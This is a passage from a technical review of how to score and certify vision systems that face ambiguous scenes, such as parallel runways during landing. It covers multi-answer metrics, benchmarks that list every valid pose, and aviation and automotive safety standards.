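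Random poses also leave out the circumstances that make a wrong choice likely. A test set should include a late change of runway, an unlit runway beside a lit taxiway, and a map that omits a new runway. Engineers can create these cases, but they can't infer from the results how often such cases occur in service.

### Scoring several answers

If a system reports several answers, its score should depend on whether they are valid, whether any valid answer is missing and whether the probabilities are right. No simple score covers all of this. Suppose that offsets of 0 m and 200 m are equally likely to be the requested one, and that an answer counts as correct if it is within 5 m. The table compares five possible outputs, using the definitions of precision and recall from Meden, Brazi and colleagues (2024), in *BOP-Distrib*:

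| Output | Mean distance to the nearest valid answer | Precision | Recall | Best-of-*k* error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m only | 0 m | 100% | 50% | 100 m |
| 100 m only | 100 m | 0% | 0% | 100 m |
| 0 m and 200 m, 50% each | 0 m | 100% | 100% | 0 m |
| 0 m (99%) and 200 m (1%) | 0 m | 100% | 51% | 0 m |
| Every 10 m from −300 m to 300 m, equal weights | 102 m | 3% | 3% | 0 m |

The distance to the nearest valid answer, which researchers often use for poses, doesn't reveal that a model has left out the second runway.

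Best-of-$k$ error is the distance from the requested value to the closest of the model's $k$ answers. It rewards coverage, but picking the closest answer requires knowing the truth. The 61 answers in the bottom row ignore the image completely, yet their best-of-$k$ error is zero. In flight, nobody could tell the system which of the 61 to use. Best-of-$k$ error is therefore useful for checking whether any of the model's answers is close to the requested value, but it doesn't measure how accurately the aircraft would land.

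Meden and colleagues define precision as the total probability of the answers close to some valid pose. For recall, each of the $N$ valid poses contributes the probability of its closest answer, up to $1/N$. Without these probability weights, recall would be the share of valid poses with an answer nearby, and the 61 answers would score 100%.

The cap of $1/N$ assumes that all valid poses are equally likely. That is reasonable for a symmetrical object, but not for runways when the flight plan makes one much more likely. If the true odds are 99 to 1, the output in the fourth row is exactly right, but its recall is only 51%.

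Likelihood, which is also used as a training loss, does take unequal odds into account, and over many cases the model with the correct distribution gets the best average. But this average is not very sensitive to a rare second answer. If the second runway has a probability of 1% and the model gives it 0.01%, the average loss rises by only 0.036, about as much as if the model overstated its measurement noise by 22%. A landing system would need a separate check of the probabilities it assigns to rare candidates, because the decision to go around depends on them under the illustrative costs used earlier.

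### Benchmarks with every valid pose

These scores require test data that lists every valid answer. BOP, a widely used set of benchmarks for estimating object poses, normally supplies one true pose per image and one list of symmetries per object. That list doesn't depend on what the camera can see, so for the earlier cup with a hidden handle it would contain no symmetry, even though the image fits many angles.

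Meden and colleagues calculate a separate list for each image:

1. For each point on the object's surface, they work out in advance which movements of the object would leave that point on the surface, within a tolerance.
2. For a given image, they find the points that the camera can see, and keep the movements that work for nearly all of them.
3. They simulate the depth image for each remaining pose and discard those that differ visibly from the original view, for example because a hidden part would come into sight.

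One example object has infinitely many valid rotations when only its round core is visible, six when the sides of its head are visible, and one when a small hole is visible. The benchmark's lists of valid poses depend on a threshold for how large a feature must be to count as visible. If the threshold is too high, the benchmark accepts poses that the image rules out.

When Meden and colleagues rescored existing single-pose methods with the new lists of correct answers, the ranking changed considerably. Some of the earlier differences between methods therefore arose because the earlier lists were incomplete, much as happened with ImageNet's single labels.

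Brazi, Meden and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark in *Corr2Distrib* to test a method that matches points in the image to points on the object. Conventional solvers calculate a pose from three matches chosen at random. If an object looks the same in six orientations, three otherwise correct matches agree on one orientation only once in 36 attempts. Brazi and colleagues instead train a network to propose an orientation from each match, then group the matches that agree. They report better results than two earlier methods that also return several poses. They add that a full list of poses can matter in a factory, because an inspection system should neither pass nor fail an assembly when the part that would settle an object's orientation is hidden.

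### What standards and guidance require

Cappi and colleagues explain that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the operational design domain (ODD) for an individual AI component instead of the whole aircraft. For parallel runways, a detector's ODD can therefore exclude the choice between them while the aircraft's ODD includes it, provided that another component makes the choice. But each team may then assume that the other has dealt with the problem, so the safety case has to state which component selects the runway and how reliable that component must be.

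A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been preparing more detailed guidance, ED-324/ARP6983, which was not yet published when Cappi and colleagues described it in 2024. Developers would have to list the parameters of the ODD, give each a range and, where applicable, a distribution, and show that the data covers them. They would also have to consider unusual inputs, such as edge cases and novelties. The number of runways in view could be one of these parameters, and developers would then have to collect enough two-runway images.

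Cappi and colleagues mention no requirement that specifically covers several candidates. The closest is a requirement for accurate data, which partly concerns "the degree of ambiguity of the representation". They apply it to the labels, each of which must identify a runway unambiguously. However, an image of two identical runways is still ambiguous even if one of them has a precise label.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the system is broken. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) summarise its model of cause and effect in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. A triggering condition exposes a weakness in a component, making its output inadequate, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. Ambiguity fits this model. In the earlier example of a red signal for turning left and a green one for going straight, the two signals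 are the triggering condition, and the weakness is that the network reports one colour without knowing the car's lane. If a car turning left gets the inadequate output "green", it may drive through a red light.

The standard also requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in service for new ones. Parallel runways and multiple traffic lights are known scenarios, so developers have little excuse for leaving them to be discovered at that stage. However, Abrecht and colleagues stress that nobody can specify an ODD in full detail, so any list of scenarios will omit some ambiguous scenes.

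The most detailed public example of how a regulator might assess a landing camera comes from the Swiss company Daedalean, which worked first with EASA and then with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) applies a development process that adds checks of the training data, the training and the finished network to the usual steps for aviation software. Its hazard analysis includes erroneous guidance during landing without any indication to the crew. Guidance to a parallel runway would be one example, although the executive summary doesn't mention parallel runways.

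The project's flight tests consisted of eighteen approaches in Florida. Even if two runways had been in view every time and the system had never confused them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 15%.

A newer proposal would replace some of the prescribed steps with a structured argument. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing standards may not be adequate for AI. The proposal would require developers to argue that the specification describes what users need (intent), that the product meets the specification (correctness), and that anything the product does beyond the specification is harmless (innocuity). The FAA sponsored the research but has not adopted it as policy.

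A specification that requires the offset from "the runway" without identifying which runway would not satisfy the intent property. But the example that Paul and colleagues analyse doesn't test this point, because their hypothetical system keeps the aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, when the runway has already been chosen.
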